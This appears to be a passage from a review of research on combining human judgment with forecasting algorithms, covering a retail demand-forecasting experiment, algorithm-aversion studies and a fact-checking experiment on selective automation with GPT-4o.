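- For established products, more intervention makes forecasts more accurate.
- At two weeks, automation is more accurate than either of the other designs.
- At 13 weeks, augmentation is the most accurate design for established products and the least accurate for new ones.

The researchers based their reasoning on earlier findings that people see patterns in random noise and give too much weight to the latest figures. A new product's short, noisy sales record makes both mistakes more likely, while an algorithm can look for related movements in the sales of other products. An established product has a long enough record for the algorithm to learn its usual sales pattern, so the forecaster can concentrate on events that the record doesn't contain, such as a competitor's plans. The length of the forecast also matters because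 people tend to make small changes to short-term forecasts that add more noise than information. For longer periods, they rely more on the long-run average, which is more stable.

Two of these predictions conflict over two-week forecasts for established products. Augmentation should give the best forecasts if more intervention always helps with established products, but automation should if it always forecasts best at two weeks. In the experiment, neither augmentation nor automation gave the best two-week forecasts for these products.

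### How they estimated the errors

For the two-week forecasts, the error is the gap between forecast and actual demand, as a percentage of actual demand. If the forecast is 150 units and the retailer orders 100, the error is 50%. The error can't exceed 100% when a forecast is too low, because the lowest possible forecast is zero, but it has no limit when a forecast is too high.

A plain comparison of averages could mislead if one group happened to contain more products that are hard to forecast. The researchers therefore used augmented inverse propensity weighting, a method that estimates what the average error would have been if the firm had put every product under the same design. For each design, it averages this quantity over all the products:

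m + d(y − m)/p

Here m is the error that a regression predicts for the product under that design, y is the product's actual error, and d is 1 if the product was under that design and 0 if it was not. The term p is the estimated probability that a product with the same price, category, rate of sale and priority to the retailer would get that design.

Suppose that seven similar products each had a one-in-seven chance of augmentation, and one of them received it. The regression predicts an error of 60% for all seven, but the augmented product's actual error is 80%. The other six products enter the average at 60%, and the augmented product enters at 60% plus seven times the 20-point difference, or 200%. The average over all seven is then 80%, so one observation has corrected the prediction for the whole set. In a large sample, the method gives the right answer if either the regression or the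 estimated probabilities are correct.

The actual share of products under augmentation is also about one in seven. Each of those products therefore counts as about seven in the estimate, so a few very bad forecasts can change it a lot.

Random assignment should have made the groups similar, so the adjustment is mostly a precaution. Adjusting for turnover, or how fast a product sells, could do some harm, because turnover depends partly on how much stock the retailer holds, and the forecast influences that. If the researchers measured turnover after the experiment began, the adjustment may have removed part of the effect they were looking for.

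### The errors under each design

The table gives the estimated averages, with standard errors in brackets. Revilla and colleagues label the figures as percentages, but they are proportions, so 0.50 means an error of 50%.

| Products and period | Automation | Adjustable automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established, 2 weeks | 0.50 (0.03) | 0.31 (0.03) | 0.55 (0.08) |
| Established, 13 weeks | 1.59 (0.09) | 1.35 (0.08) | 0.78 (0.06) |
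| New, 2 weeks | 0.81 (0.09) | 1.00 (0.17) | 1.99 (0.50) |
| New, 13 weeks | 1.05 (0.07) | 0.92 (0.05) | 2.23 (0.39) |

The researchers also report "average treatment effects", a term that normally means a difference between two averages but here means a proportional change. For established products at 13 weeks, the effect of augmentation compared with automation is −0.51 (0.78/1.59 − 1), so augmentation roughly halved the error. For new products at two weeks, the effect is +1.47, so the error under augmentation was nearly two and a half times the error under automation.

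Revilla and colleagues emphasize these two comparisons most, and the table supports that emphasis. The forecasters' average error of 199% on new products means that some of their forecasts were about three times actual demand or higher, since a forecast that is too low can't be wrong by more than 100%.

The other two rows fit the predictions less well. For established products at two weeks, adjustable automation had by far the lowest error, and augmentation did no better than automation. Revilla and colleagues still say the results support the prediction that more intervention improves forecasts for established products. For new products at 13 weeks, adjustable automation again had the lowest estimated error, at 0.92 against 1.05 for automation. That difference could be chance, but it fits poorly with their conclusion that the results "fully" support the prediction that more intervention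 makes forecasts for new products worse.

Even at two weeks, the evidence against adjustable automation for new products is weak. The error was about a quarter higher than with automation, but the standard error of that increase is almost as large as the increase itself. The data show that letting people intervene at every step did harm with new products, but not that letting them intervene at two steps did.

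The article's closing framework fits the table better than its verdicts on the predictions do. The framework recommends augmentation for long forecasts of established products, automation for short forecasts of new ones, and moderate intervention in between. Those in-between cases are where adjustable automation had the lowest figures.

The article's tables are more reliable than its prose. Revilla and colleagues write that the 13-week error for established products is lower under automation than under augmentation or adjustable automation, but in the table it is higher, at 1.59 compared with 0.78 and 1.35. For the two-week forecasts of these products, they write that adjustable automation does worse than both augmentation and automation, but in the table it does better than both. They also don't mark the 42% drop in error from adjustable automation to augmentation at 13 weeks as statistically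 significant, although the drop is eight times its standard error.

Each product had one design, which produced both its short and its long forecast, so a firm can't pick the best number in each row. For established products, augmentation gives 0.55 at two weeks and 0.78 at 13, while adjustable automation gives 0.31 and 1.35. The choice between them depends on whether the firm loses more from sending the wrong deliveries next week or from planning the wrong production for the quarter. Applying the forecasters' extra changes only to the later weeks might give the better number for both the short and the long forecast, but the experiment did not include this.

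Sorting products by age reduces the forecasting error a little, but most of the benefit comes from choosing adjustable automation. With the study's mix of new and established products, the average two-week error would be about 0.58 if the firm automated everything, 0.94 if it used augmentation for everything and 0.50 if it used adjustable automation for everything. It would be about 0.45 if the firm used adjustable automation for established products and automation for new ones.

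### What the 13-week figure measures

The 13-week figures may not be errors. Ye Ma, one of the four researchers, had already written about the forecasting system in his MIT master's thesis, *Human-Machine Teaming for Intelligent Demand Planning* (Ma, 2020). The thesis reports the same product counts, 873 under automation and 746 under adjustable automation, so this is almost certainly the same experiment. Its 13-week measure, "layout accuracy", is 100% when the forecast matches demand, higher when the forecast is too high and lower when it is too low.

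The 2023 article calls its measure "layout accuracy error". The definition is hard to follow, but 100% also seems to mean that the forecast equals demand. If the two measures are the same, the ideal value in the 13-week rows is 1, so a lower figure is not always better.

On that reading, automation overestimated demand for established products by 59% on average and adjustable automation overestimated it by 35%, while augmentation underestimated it by 22% and so was still the most accurate. For new products, automation was 5% too high, adjustable automation 8% too low and augmentation 123% too high. Automation is now slightly more accurate than adjustable automation for new products, so the result that fit poorly with the prediction about them disappears.

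This preserves the prediction, but an average ratio is a poor measure of accuracy. If a firm forecasts double the actual demand for half its products and no demand for the other half, the ratios average 1. As average ratios, the 13-week figures would show whether a design tends to forecast too much or too little, but not how wrong a typical forecast was.

The time horizon is also in doubt. Revilla and colleagues treat two and 13 weeks as how far ahead the forecasts reached. Ma describes them as the number of recent weeks over which the company measured its results. If Ma is right, the experiment compares a short stretch of past performance with a long one, and it is weak evidence that people are better at predicting the more distant future. Either way, the two measures use different formulas, so automation's figures of 0.50 and 1.59 are not evidence that its long forecasts were three times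 worse than its short ones.

### Manual forecasts, stock levels and the extra steps

Ma's thesis includes a fourth group of 1,281 records, for which the supplier kept its old manual process. It also reports how much stock the retailer held. The averages below combine new and established products.

| Measure | Manual | Automation | Adjustable automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-week figure | 3.04 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.35 |
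| 2-week error | 1.65 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Units in stock per warehouse | 1,277 | 511 | 381 | 680 |

All three designs did far better than the manual process, but the improvement can't all be credited to the algorithm. In the manual process, forecasters had no time to work through the retailer's own forecast, so they ignored it and multiplied the national forecast by the retailer's average past share. The new system introduced the retailer's forecast and the algorithm at the same time. Ma offers both as explanations for the improvement, but their effects can't be separated using his data.

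When all products are analyzed together, accuracy hardly differs among the three designs. The only difference that reaches even the weakest level of significance is in the two-week error, which is higher under augmentation than under adjustable automation. (Ma reports a rise of four percentage points, but the rise calculated from his averages is 37%.) The helpful and harmful effects of augmentation largely cancel out, which is a good reason to look at new and established products separately, as the 2023 article does.

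Stock levels differed more. Compared with automation, the retailer held 25% less stock under adjustable automation and 33% more under augmentation. Sales did not differ significantly. In a short summary of the thesis, Ma (2020) names adjustable automation as the best design overall, largely because of the lower stock. Holding less stock ties up less money, but it is only an improvement if products don't run out more often, and Ma does not report shortages. The 2023 article doesn't cover stock and bases its case for augmentation only on forecast figures.

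Ma also divided the products by how fast they sold. For slow sellers, the two-week error fell from 0.39 under automation to 0.22 under adjustable automation. For fast sellers, there was no significant difference. Ma suggests that forecasters knew about coming promotions while the algorithm learned only from past sales. But the algorithm already had the scheduled promotions, so the forecasters' advantage probably came from promotions that nobody had entered in time, or from something else.

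The thesis shows that moving from two intervention points to all of them mainly let forecasters change the finished forecast and decide, before the six steps, whether to use the retailer's forecast for a product at all. They rarely had to correct product codes, and they adjusted the customer forecast at step 3 only around the biggest promotions, once or twice a year. By default, the system ignored that retailer's forecast if the retailer's earlier forecasts had been below 50% or above 150% of demand, but under augmentation a forecaster could restore it.

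Either kind of change might explain the huge errors on new products. A forecaster might have trusted an overoptimistic retailer, or added a hopeful figure from the marketing department at the end. Neither publication reports how often the forecasters intervened, at which steps, or whether the changed forecasts were better than the originals. The experiment therefore shows the effect of allowing people to intervene, which a firm decides when it picks a design, but not which interventions the firm should discourage.

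### How far the results carry

The biggest gap for anyone who wants to act on the results is that the researchers did not measure how many hours each design took. If the 15 forecasters shared the products evenly, each had about 18 under augmentation and 50 under adjustable automation. Extending augmentation to every established product would require each forecaster to take about 92 through all the steps every week. They might do this less carefully than they did with 18, which would shrink the gain at 13 weeks. They would also have less time for other work, an effect that is included in the triage models but was not measured in this experiment.

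The system produced forecasts throughout the 50 weeks, but the researchers analysed only the last week, so the results cannot show whether the forecasters learned when to leave the algorithm's forecasts unchanged or whether the algorithm caught up with the forecasters. An unusual promotion in that week could also have affected a whole product category.

China locked down the city of Wuhan in January 2020, and most of the 13 weeks before the experiment ended fell within the country's first outbreak of COVID-19. Revilla and colleagues discuss the pandemic as a situation to which their findings might apply, but they do not consider how it affected their own data. They write that forecasters who relied on experience often predicted badly during the pandemic. That might make people look worse in this experiment than they would in a normal year, but an algorithm trained on normal sales was at the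 same disadvantage, so it is hard to guess which design the timing favoured.

Product age is only a rough measure of uncertainty. A new scent of a popular shampoo may sell very predictably, while a ten-year-old product can lose half its buyers to a rival. The forecasters also had less practice with the new products. None was more than six months old at the end, so none can have spent the full 50 weeks under its design. The forecasters' poor results with new products may be due as much to unfamiliarity as to uncertain demand. If so, the same people might do better with a new product in a category that hardly changes.

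The sample may also be smaller than it looks. Ma counts a product once for each distribution centre, and says that the retailer's weekly file covered around 1,000 products. If the 1,888 "products" in the later article are combinations of product and distribution centre, many of them are near-copies of one another and the standard errors are too small. This would affect the estimate for new products under augmentation most, because it rests on only about 70 of them if new products were as common in that group as in the whole sample.

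Revilla and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one task with one algorithm, and that other industries might give different results. The supplier was also unusually well equipped, with experienced forecasters, a direct data link to the retailer and the retailer's own forecasts. A smaller firm with poorer data might gain more from human knowledge, or it might have nobody who has it.

### Work since 2023

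Nobody appears to have repeated the three-way comparison or published a critique of its statistics. Saenz and Devadrita Nair have since written a guide for managers, *Pair People and AI for Better Product Demand Forecasting* (2024), which draws on research at several companies but does not repeat the experiment.

*Algorithm-Human-Algorithm* (Chen, Jain and Karamshetty, 2023) proposes a way to decide whether to let people revise the forecast for each product in each store, rather than choosing one design per product type. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* reports that training the algorithm on human judgments gives better accuracy than letting people adjust its output. This would keep the forecasters' knowledge without letting them set the final forecast.

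Neither approach explains why forecasters change a forecast. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, find that managers react more strongly to errors from AI than to errors from a traditional model with the same record. The forecasters in the 2023 experiment may have reacted the same way, overruling the system after a week of poor forecasts even when they had no new information to add. Revilla and colleagues did not measure trust, which they name as a subject for future research.

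## Laboratory experiments on letting people adjust an algorithm

The supplier in the retail experiment decided which design each product got, and its forecasters had to work with the algorithm. Many employees have more choice. A psychologist, for instance, can make a diagnosis without opening the software the clinic bought. If people ignore an algorithm they can't change but accept one they can change, letting them adjust it may improve decisions even when the adjustments do some harm.

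Suppose an algorithm's forecasts miss by 10 units on average and employees' own forecasts miss by 20. If half the employees use the algorithm, the average error is 15. If 80% use it once they can adjust it, and their adjustments raise its error to 12, the average falls to 13.6. Making everyone use the algorithm unchanged would reduce the error to 10, so this argument for adjustability only works where the organisation can't or won't require this.

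### Why people abandon algorithms that beat them

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named people's reluctance to use an algorithm that is more accurate than they are. They suspected that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. For example, a driver may forgive themselves for picking a slow detour but stop trusting a navigation system that picks the same one.

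In the first of their five experiments, 361 people played an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. One group began with 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were. Another group saw how accurate a statistical model was, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus for forecasting ten more students would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. In two of the other experiments, people instead ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers.

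In every experiment, people made larger errors than the model, by 15–29% for the students and 90–97% for the states. Yet in all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it. Watching a person make larger errors did not significantly reduce their likelihood of choosing that person. Of the 741 people who saw both forecasters, 610 saw the model do better. Even they chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in one of the four comparisons the difference could be due to chance.

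Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. In the largest experiment, the control group expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, although it could place only about six correctly. People who had watched it perform guessed about 15, which was still too high. Their estimates of average error were better. Those who had seen both forecasters estimated the model's error at 6.5 ranks and their own at 8.3, so on average they recognized that the model was more accurate. But across the five experiments, most people who had seen the model perform bet on the human.

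Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people often prefer algorithmic judgment, citing how widely people rely on search engines and film recommendations. In one of their experiments, 88% of participants chose an algorithm's advice over another person's. What people had to give up may partly explain the difference from the 2015 results. Most of the 2015 experiments made people choose between the model and their own judgment, and more of them chose the model when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts. The algorithm in the 88% experiment was also almost perfect, so there was little error to put participants off.

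### Forecasts that people can change a little

If people avoid algorithms because they can't bear errors they can't correct, letting them correct those errors might be enough to win them over. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. Participants saw nine facts about an American high-school student, such as favourite subject and family background, and predicted the student's percentile on a national maths test. A model used the same nine facts, and participants were told that its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In the laboratory version, participants earned a $5 bonus if their own average error over 20 students was five percentiles or less, and $1 less for each additional five percentiles of error.

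Before starting, people chose between their own forecasts and the model's. The researchers varied how much people who chose the model could change its forecasts.

| Experiment | Change allowed | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | None | 32% |
| Laboratory | Up to 10 percentiles on each forecast | 76% |
| Laboratory | Any change, but to only 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| Online | None | 47% |
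| Online | Up to 10 percentiles on each forecast | 71% |
| Online | Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Online | Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

The groups that could make changes had smaller errors and earned more because more of their members used the model, and the members' own forecasts were no more accurate.

The last three rows are surprising because a limit of two percentiles attracted almost as many people as a limit of ten, even though it gives almost no control over a model that typically misses by 17.5. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the result but care much less about how much. People who chose the model also left much of their allowance unused, which supports this conclusion. They moved the forecasts by an average of 5.0 percentiles with a limit of ten, 2.6 with a limit of five and 1.3 with a limit of two.

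There are more mundane explanations too. None of the three limits allowed a large enough adjustment to correct a typical error, so they differed little in how much accuracy people could gain. The fixed option was also worded as an offer to "use only" the model's estimates, while the adjustable ones dropped the "only" and mentioned adjusting "if need be", which sounds less like giving up control. And with about 200 people per group, the results don't rule out a drop of around ten points between the loosest limit and the tightest.

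These people had chosen the model before they saw it make a mistake, and aversion usually begins after people see one. In a third experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts with an assigned method, learned how large their errors had been, and then chose a method for ten more. More than 80% of each group kept using the model in some form. Of those who had been able to adjust it in the first round, 30% chose to use it unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who had been required to use it unchanged. Having some control seems to have made people more willing to use the model without it. However, the second group had made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they had not yet learned how inaccurate their own forecasts were.

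The average errors in the second round were:

- own forecasts only: 24.5 percentiles
- model's forecasts, with any change allowed: 20.3
- model's forecasts, with changes of up to ten percentiles: 17.9
- model's forecasts, unchanged: 18.2

The gap between the last two could easily be due to chance. People had chosen these methods themselves, but the results were in the same direction in the first round, when they had no choice. In that round, people who could change the forecasts freely did significantly worse than the unchanged model, while those with a ten-percentile limit did about as well as the model. Average bonuses barely differed, at 18 cents for people who could change the forecasts freely and 19 cents for the others.

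So the adjustments themselves did not improve accuracy, and the whole benefit came from getting people to use the model. A rough calculation combines these errors with the shares of people who chose the model in the online experiment. If 47% of people chose a fixed model, the average error would be 21.5 percentiles. If 71% chose a model they could adjust by up to ten percentiles, the error would be 19.8. If the same 71% chose a model they could adjust without limit, the error would again be 21.5, because the harm from the adjustments would cancel the benefit of the extra users.

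Dietvorst and colleagues gave 1,040 people the airline-passenger task. Some could move each of the model's 20 forecasts by up to five ranks, and others could change ten of them by any amount. About 75% of people given either option chose the model, compared with 47% of those who couldn't change its forecasts. But those who could change ten forecasts were no more accurate overall than those who couldn't change any. Their changes averaged 4.2 ranks, nearly as much as the model's average error of 4.3.

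Letting people adjust forecasts probably also makes them more willing to accept forecasts from other people, not just from algorithms. In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some people the model's forecasts and others the forecasts of another participant. Permission to adjust the forecasts raised acceptance of the model's from 46% to 69% and of the other participant's from 21% to 41%. People seem to dislike committing to anyone else's judgment, and to find it easier when they can change it.

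### A human in the loop when the alternative is another person

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, reused the maths-test task to test whether people are more willing to use an algorithm when a human monitors it, and whether the monitors then improve its output. Their 292 participants, mostly students at a technical university in Zurich, chose between an algorithm's estimates and another person's, rather than their own. The researchers selected estimates that never differed by more than two percentiles for the same student, and told participants that both sources were equally accurate on average.

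In the "delegation" condition, the chosen source's estimate became the participant's answer. In the "human-in-the-loop" condition, the estimate was pre-filled and participants could change it as much as they liked. They chose a source four times, once for every five students, and got no feedback along the way.

Under delegation, people chose the algorithm 66% of the time. The right to adjust raised this by seven percentage points, a real but small increase compared with the jump from 32% to 76% in the earlier laboratory experiment. Participants had less aversion to overcome here because they did not have to give up their own judgment to a machine or watch it fail. The conditions also differed in that participants with a human in the loop had a 40% chance of receiving the source they had not chosen, so their choice mattered less. It is hard to know which way this shifted the result.

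Participants changed 63% of the estimates. They were more confident in their final answers than people who had delegated (48 out of 100, compared with 41), but their answers were slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4. When they changed an estimate, they moved it a little less if it came from the algorithm. Sele and Chugunova interpret this as a sign of automation bias, which means accepting an algorithm's output without enough checking.

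The monitors also failed to catch the worst errors, which could have justified human oversight even if it didn't improve the average. They changed 60% of the worst quarter of estimates, which were wrong by at least 26 percentiles, and 64% of the rest. When they changed an estimate, they moved it by an average of 9.6 percentiles if it was in the worst quarter and 11.3 if it was not. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the monitors failed as an "emergency brake".

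That conclusion is fair for this task but probably doesn't apply much beyond it, because the monitors knew nothing that the algorithm didn't. Two students with identical profiles would get the same estimate, say the 55th percentile, even if one scored at the 58th and the other at the 95th. Nobody who has only the profiles can tell which estimate is badly wrong. This explains why the monitors missed the large errors, but not why they changed them slightly less often than the small ones. A nurse who can see that a patient doesn't match the record has information that an algorithm using only the record lacks.

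### Moving a fixed part of the way

The participants in these experiments had no contextual information, so their best option was to leave the model's forecasts unchanged. Demand forecasters sometimes have such information, and they must then work out which forecasts to change and by how much.

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong propose that people tend towards "naïve advice-weighting", which means averaging their own prediction with the algorithm's using the same weights every time, whether or not they know anything useful that the algorithm doesn't.

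A little algebra shows what goes wrong. Let a be the algorithm's forecast, and suppose it is the best anyone could make from the data it has. Let b be the effect of the facts that only the person knows, and n the error that the person makes in reading the shared data. The person's own forecast is then a + b + n. If they give it a weight of w, their final forecast is

a + wb + wn,

when it should be a + b. They have added only part of what they know, along with part of an error that the algorithm had avoided.

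In a hypothetical example, an algorithm predicts sales of 1,000 units for each of two shampoos. The forecaster has no special knowledge of the first and guesses 1,200 from the same sales figures, but the algorithm is right. She knows that the retailer is about to drop the second from half its warehouses, and correctly guesses 500. If she always moves the algorithm's prediction halfway towards her own guess, she forecasts 1,100 for the first shampoo, which is 100 too high, and 750 for the second, which is 250 too high.

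Changing the fixed weight would improve the forecast for one shampoo and worsen it for the other. Suppose the forecaster knows a fact that should shift the forecast by 500 units for one product in ten, and her reading of the shared data is typically off by 200 units. The table compares four rules by their root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large misses. These errors exclude chance variation that nobody could predict.

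| Rule | Typical error in units |
|---|---|
| Always use the algorithm's forecast | 158 |
| Always use her own forecast | 200 |
| Average the two with the best fixed weight (38% on her own) | 124 |
| Use her own forecast only when she has a special fact | 63 |

Averaging the two forecasts is more accurate than using either alone, which may be why the habit persists. But she could halve the remaining error by asking, for each product, whether she knows anything new.

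### Asking for an edit, an input or a missing fact

An organisation can also change the question it asks the forecaster. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, consider a system that uses a person's judgment as an input but makes the final prediction itself. The usual approach is to ask for the person's own forecast. They suggest asking instead how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast to account for information the person has but the algorithm does not use. In their models, this second question leads to more accurate predictions because human judgment contains random error.

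In the notation above, a full forecast combines b and n, and the system has to estimate how much of the difference from its own figure is knowledge and how much is noise. Asking the forecaster only for her adjustment gives the system b alone. She would answer "zero" for the first shampoo and "minus 500" for the second, and her guess of 1,200 would never enter the system. If she read the shared data without error, the two questions would be equally good.

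To answer the second question, though, people have to know what the algorithm already takes into account, or they will count the same fact twice. Listing the algorithm's inputs on the screen next to the question would reduce that risk and take little effort.

In the retail supplier's version of adjustable automation, people made their changes before the software calculated the forecast. A forecaster who raises the customer's share of demand because of a sales event is entering a specific fact roughly where it belongs in the calculation, and the software works out the rest. Changing the weight on the retailer's forecast is closer to editing the final number, because a decision to trust the retailer less this week may rest on a fact or only on a feeling. Dietvorst and colleagues and Sele and Chugunova tested only changes to finished forecasts, so changes to inputs might not do the same harm.

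The benefit of letting people adjust an algorithm depends on whether they have something to add. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) tests this by grouping cases that look the same to the algorithm and checking whether people's judgments can separate them. If a teacher can tell which of 50 students with the same profile will do well, the teacher knows something that the profile leaves out, and the organisation can use the teacher's judgment for that kind of student. If the teacher can't, letting the teacher adjust the predictions for those students will mostly add noise.

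Which limit to set also depends on whether people have information the algorithm lacks. When they have none, a cap on the size of each change is safer, as the airline-passenger experiment showed. But a cap of 100 units would stop the shampoo forecaster from making the one correction that matters. If people have rare but important facts, and can tell when they have them, it probably makes more sense to allow a few changes of any size. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that tight limits may not help when forecasters know something important that the algorithm doesn't.

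### From short tasks to working professionals

Short experiments are good at isolating a cause. The researchers assigned people to conditions at random and knew every correct answer, so it is fairly safe to conclude that letting people make small changes led more of them to use the model. The effect appeared in a laboratory and online, and with two different tasks. Workplace studies can rarely separate acceptance from accuracy as clearly.

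The experiments are much weaker evidence about how large the effect would be in a job. The 2016 participants forecast 10 or 20 students in a row, for a bonus of at most $5, and most had presumably never done anything like it. Professionals have colleagues to ask and a reputation to protect, and they may have years of experience with a particular piece of software. Reluctance to use algorithms also exists outside laboratories. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a survey of 183 clinical psychologists in which only 31% used algorithms to make clinical predictions. But the survey can't show whether the other 69% would use algorithms if they could adjust the result by two points.

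Expertise could raise or lower accuracy. Experts know more, which should make their changes better. But Sele and Chugunova point out that experts may rely on recommendations less than the students in their study did, which would make the results worse whenever the algorithm is right. Experiments in radiology and fact-checking have also found that people give too little weight to algorithmic recommendations they can see but need not follow.

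The choice of whether to use the model may also be unrealistic. In the 2016 experiments, people who declined the model never saw its forecasts, whereas employees usually see the output and decide case by case how much to rely on it. Their situation is closer to the laboratory condition in which everyone saw the model's forecast and could change it freely. Forecasts in that condition differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 18.7 for people who forecast without seeing it. An organisation whose staff won't accept a limit on their changes may get much of the benefit by showing them the algorithm's forecast before they form their own.

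## Experiments comparing AI assistance with automation

In the maths-test experiments, people who could freely change the model's forecasts did better than people who never saw them, but worse than the model alone. Organisations that must let people decide will care about the comparison with unaided people, but those that are free to automate should care about the comparison with the model alone, which many studies leave out.

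*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), a working paper last revised in August 2026, makes both comparisons in an online fact-checking experiment. It also tests whether an organisation that automates selectively should show people the AI's opinion on the cases they still decide.

### Accuracy at each level of AI confidence

Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. About 65% were true. Next to each statement, they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true. GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model when the experiment ran in 2024, had no internet access, but participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and entered a lottery for another $20, with better odds for more accurate answers.

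The probabilities were calibrated, so about 70% of the statements rated 70% were true. To calibrate them, the researchers sorted GPT-4o's raw scores into 200 bins and replaced each score with the share of true statements in its bin.

Let x be the calibrated assessment. An automated system calls a statement true if x is above one half and false if it is below, so its chance of being right is the larger of x and 1 − x, written max{x, 1 − x}. Let V(x) be the chance that a person who has seen x gets the answer right. To get the most correct answers, the organisation should

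- automate the case if max{x, 1 − x} is greater than V(x), and
- otherwise pass it to a person, along with x.

An ideal reasoner would never meet the first condition, because anyone can match the AI by copying its answer. If V(x) is lower than max{x, 1 − x}, people are overruling the AI too often. This is under-response, meaning that they give the AI's output less weight than its accuracy warrants.

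The rule works whatever the reason for people's mistakes, such as carelessness, overconfidence or bad information. The organisation only needs to know how often people are right at each value of x to predict the accuracy of designs that nobody has tried. These predictions assume that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. For example, people who see 0.7 must do equally well whether the AI rated all the statements at 0.7, or rated half at 0.5 and half at 0.9 and the screen showed only the average.

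In the first stage of the experiment, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and saw the AI's assessment of every one. The table shows the rule applied to three values of x.

| AI's assessment that the statement is true | AI alone is right | Person who sees it is right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% | Automate and answer "false" |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% | Pass to a person |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% | Automate and answer "true" |

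When the AI's estimate is 0.24, people who have that estimate and a search engine get three fewer answers right per hundred than automation does, and at 0.81 they get two fewer. At 0.57, where the AI is not much better than a coin toss, they get seven more right. The estimated curve crosses the automation line at 0.33 and 0.69, so the organisation should automate everything outside that range.

This does not show up in the overall averages. Participants were right 73.5% of the time and GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3%, so a manager who looked only at these figures would see no reason to prefer either.

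The shape of V also determines how much information to give people. The estimated curve is convex, or roughly U-shaped, so more precise information makes people more accurate. Suppose that 50 statements have an assessment of 0.24 and 50 have an assessment of 0.81. People who see the separate figures get about 76 of the 100 right. If they see only the average, 0.525, the curve implies that they get about 63 right.

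In the model by Athey and colleagues, a better AI can make employees so much less diligent that decisions get worse. The fact-checkers did put in less effort, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when it put the probability at 50%. But they were still far more accurate on the statements where the AI was confident, so there was no reason to hide its assessments from them.

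### Five ways to divide the fact-checking

Agarwal and colleagues used the curve to design several policies and predict how accurate each would be. In the second stage, 2,000 new participants each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five policies, in random order.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases, and show people the assessment on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
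| Automate confident cases, and leave the rest to people without the assessment | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the exact assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of only three assessments | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

The times are averages over all statements, counting automated ones as zero. People who did not see individual assessments still knew what share of the statements they were judging were true.

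When people saw the AI's assessments of the cases left to them, selective automation was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than full automation and 2.6 points more accurate than having people decide every case with AI assistance. Showing the assessments accounted for only 0.2 points of these gains, which could easily be chance. By design, people were left with the cases where the AI's confidence is low, and someone about to search the web learns little from being told that a statement is 45% or 60% likely to be true.

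Assistance helped much more when people had to decide every statement themselves. It raised their accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points, and showing three levels, like the colours of a traffic light, worked as well as showing exact percentages. This is useful for an organisation that can't automate, but one that can would gain a percentage point of accuracy by letting the AI decide alone, and would save the 45 seconds that assisted people spent on each statement.

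Even the best policy uses about 33 minutes of human time per 100 statements to produce 1.6 more correct answers than full automation, or one additional correct answer for every 21 minutes of work. That may be worthwhile for a newspaper facing a libel suit but not for a website checking trivia.

The predictions ranked the main options correctly, and all were within 1.6 points of the measured results. But the predicted benefit of assistance when people decide everything was 6.2 points, nearly twice the measured figure. Together, the five first-stage predictions also missed by more than chance would usually explain (p = 0.01). The researchers think that statements on which the AI was confident were slightly easier for people too, which breaks the assumption behind V and would explain why unaided people did better than predicted.

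A triage method that treats people's unaided accuracy as fixed would have done worse. It would have predicted 61% accuracy for statements on which people saw the lowest of the three assessments, while the curve correctly predicted 73%. People make use of knowing that a statement is probably false, so their accuracy depends on the assessment they see as well as on how hard the statement is.

More elaborate designs could improve accuracy only slightly in this task. The researchers calculated that a statistical model using both the AI's assessment and the assisted person's stated probability would be 75.3% accurate, barely above the 74.9% from selective automation. They also considered exaggerating the AI's confidence to offset people's under-response to it. Accuracy would rise to 74.7% if people took the exaggerated figures at face value. Once people learned to discount them, it would fall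 to 73.3%, slightly less than if they were shown the AI's actual confidence.

### Why the fact-checkers did worse than the AI

The drop in effort explains little of the under-response. Seeing the assessments reduced the time people spent by only about 8% overall, and the quality of their own evidence hardly changed except on statements that the AI confidently rated false. On those statements, people's own evidence would have led them to the right answer 2.7 points less often than if they had not seen the assessment.

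The remaining explanations are that people trusted the AI too little or trusted their own research too much. Either would make them overrule good advice, so counting their mistakes isn't enough to distinguish the two.

Agarwal and colleagues first estimated how strong people's own evidence was, using the condition in which nobody saw the AI's assessments. In that condition, differences between people's stated probabilities could only come from their own knowledge and searches. The researchers then worked out how much weight people gave that evidence when they also saw the AI's assessment.

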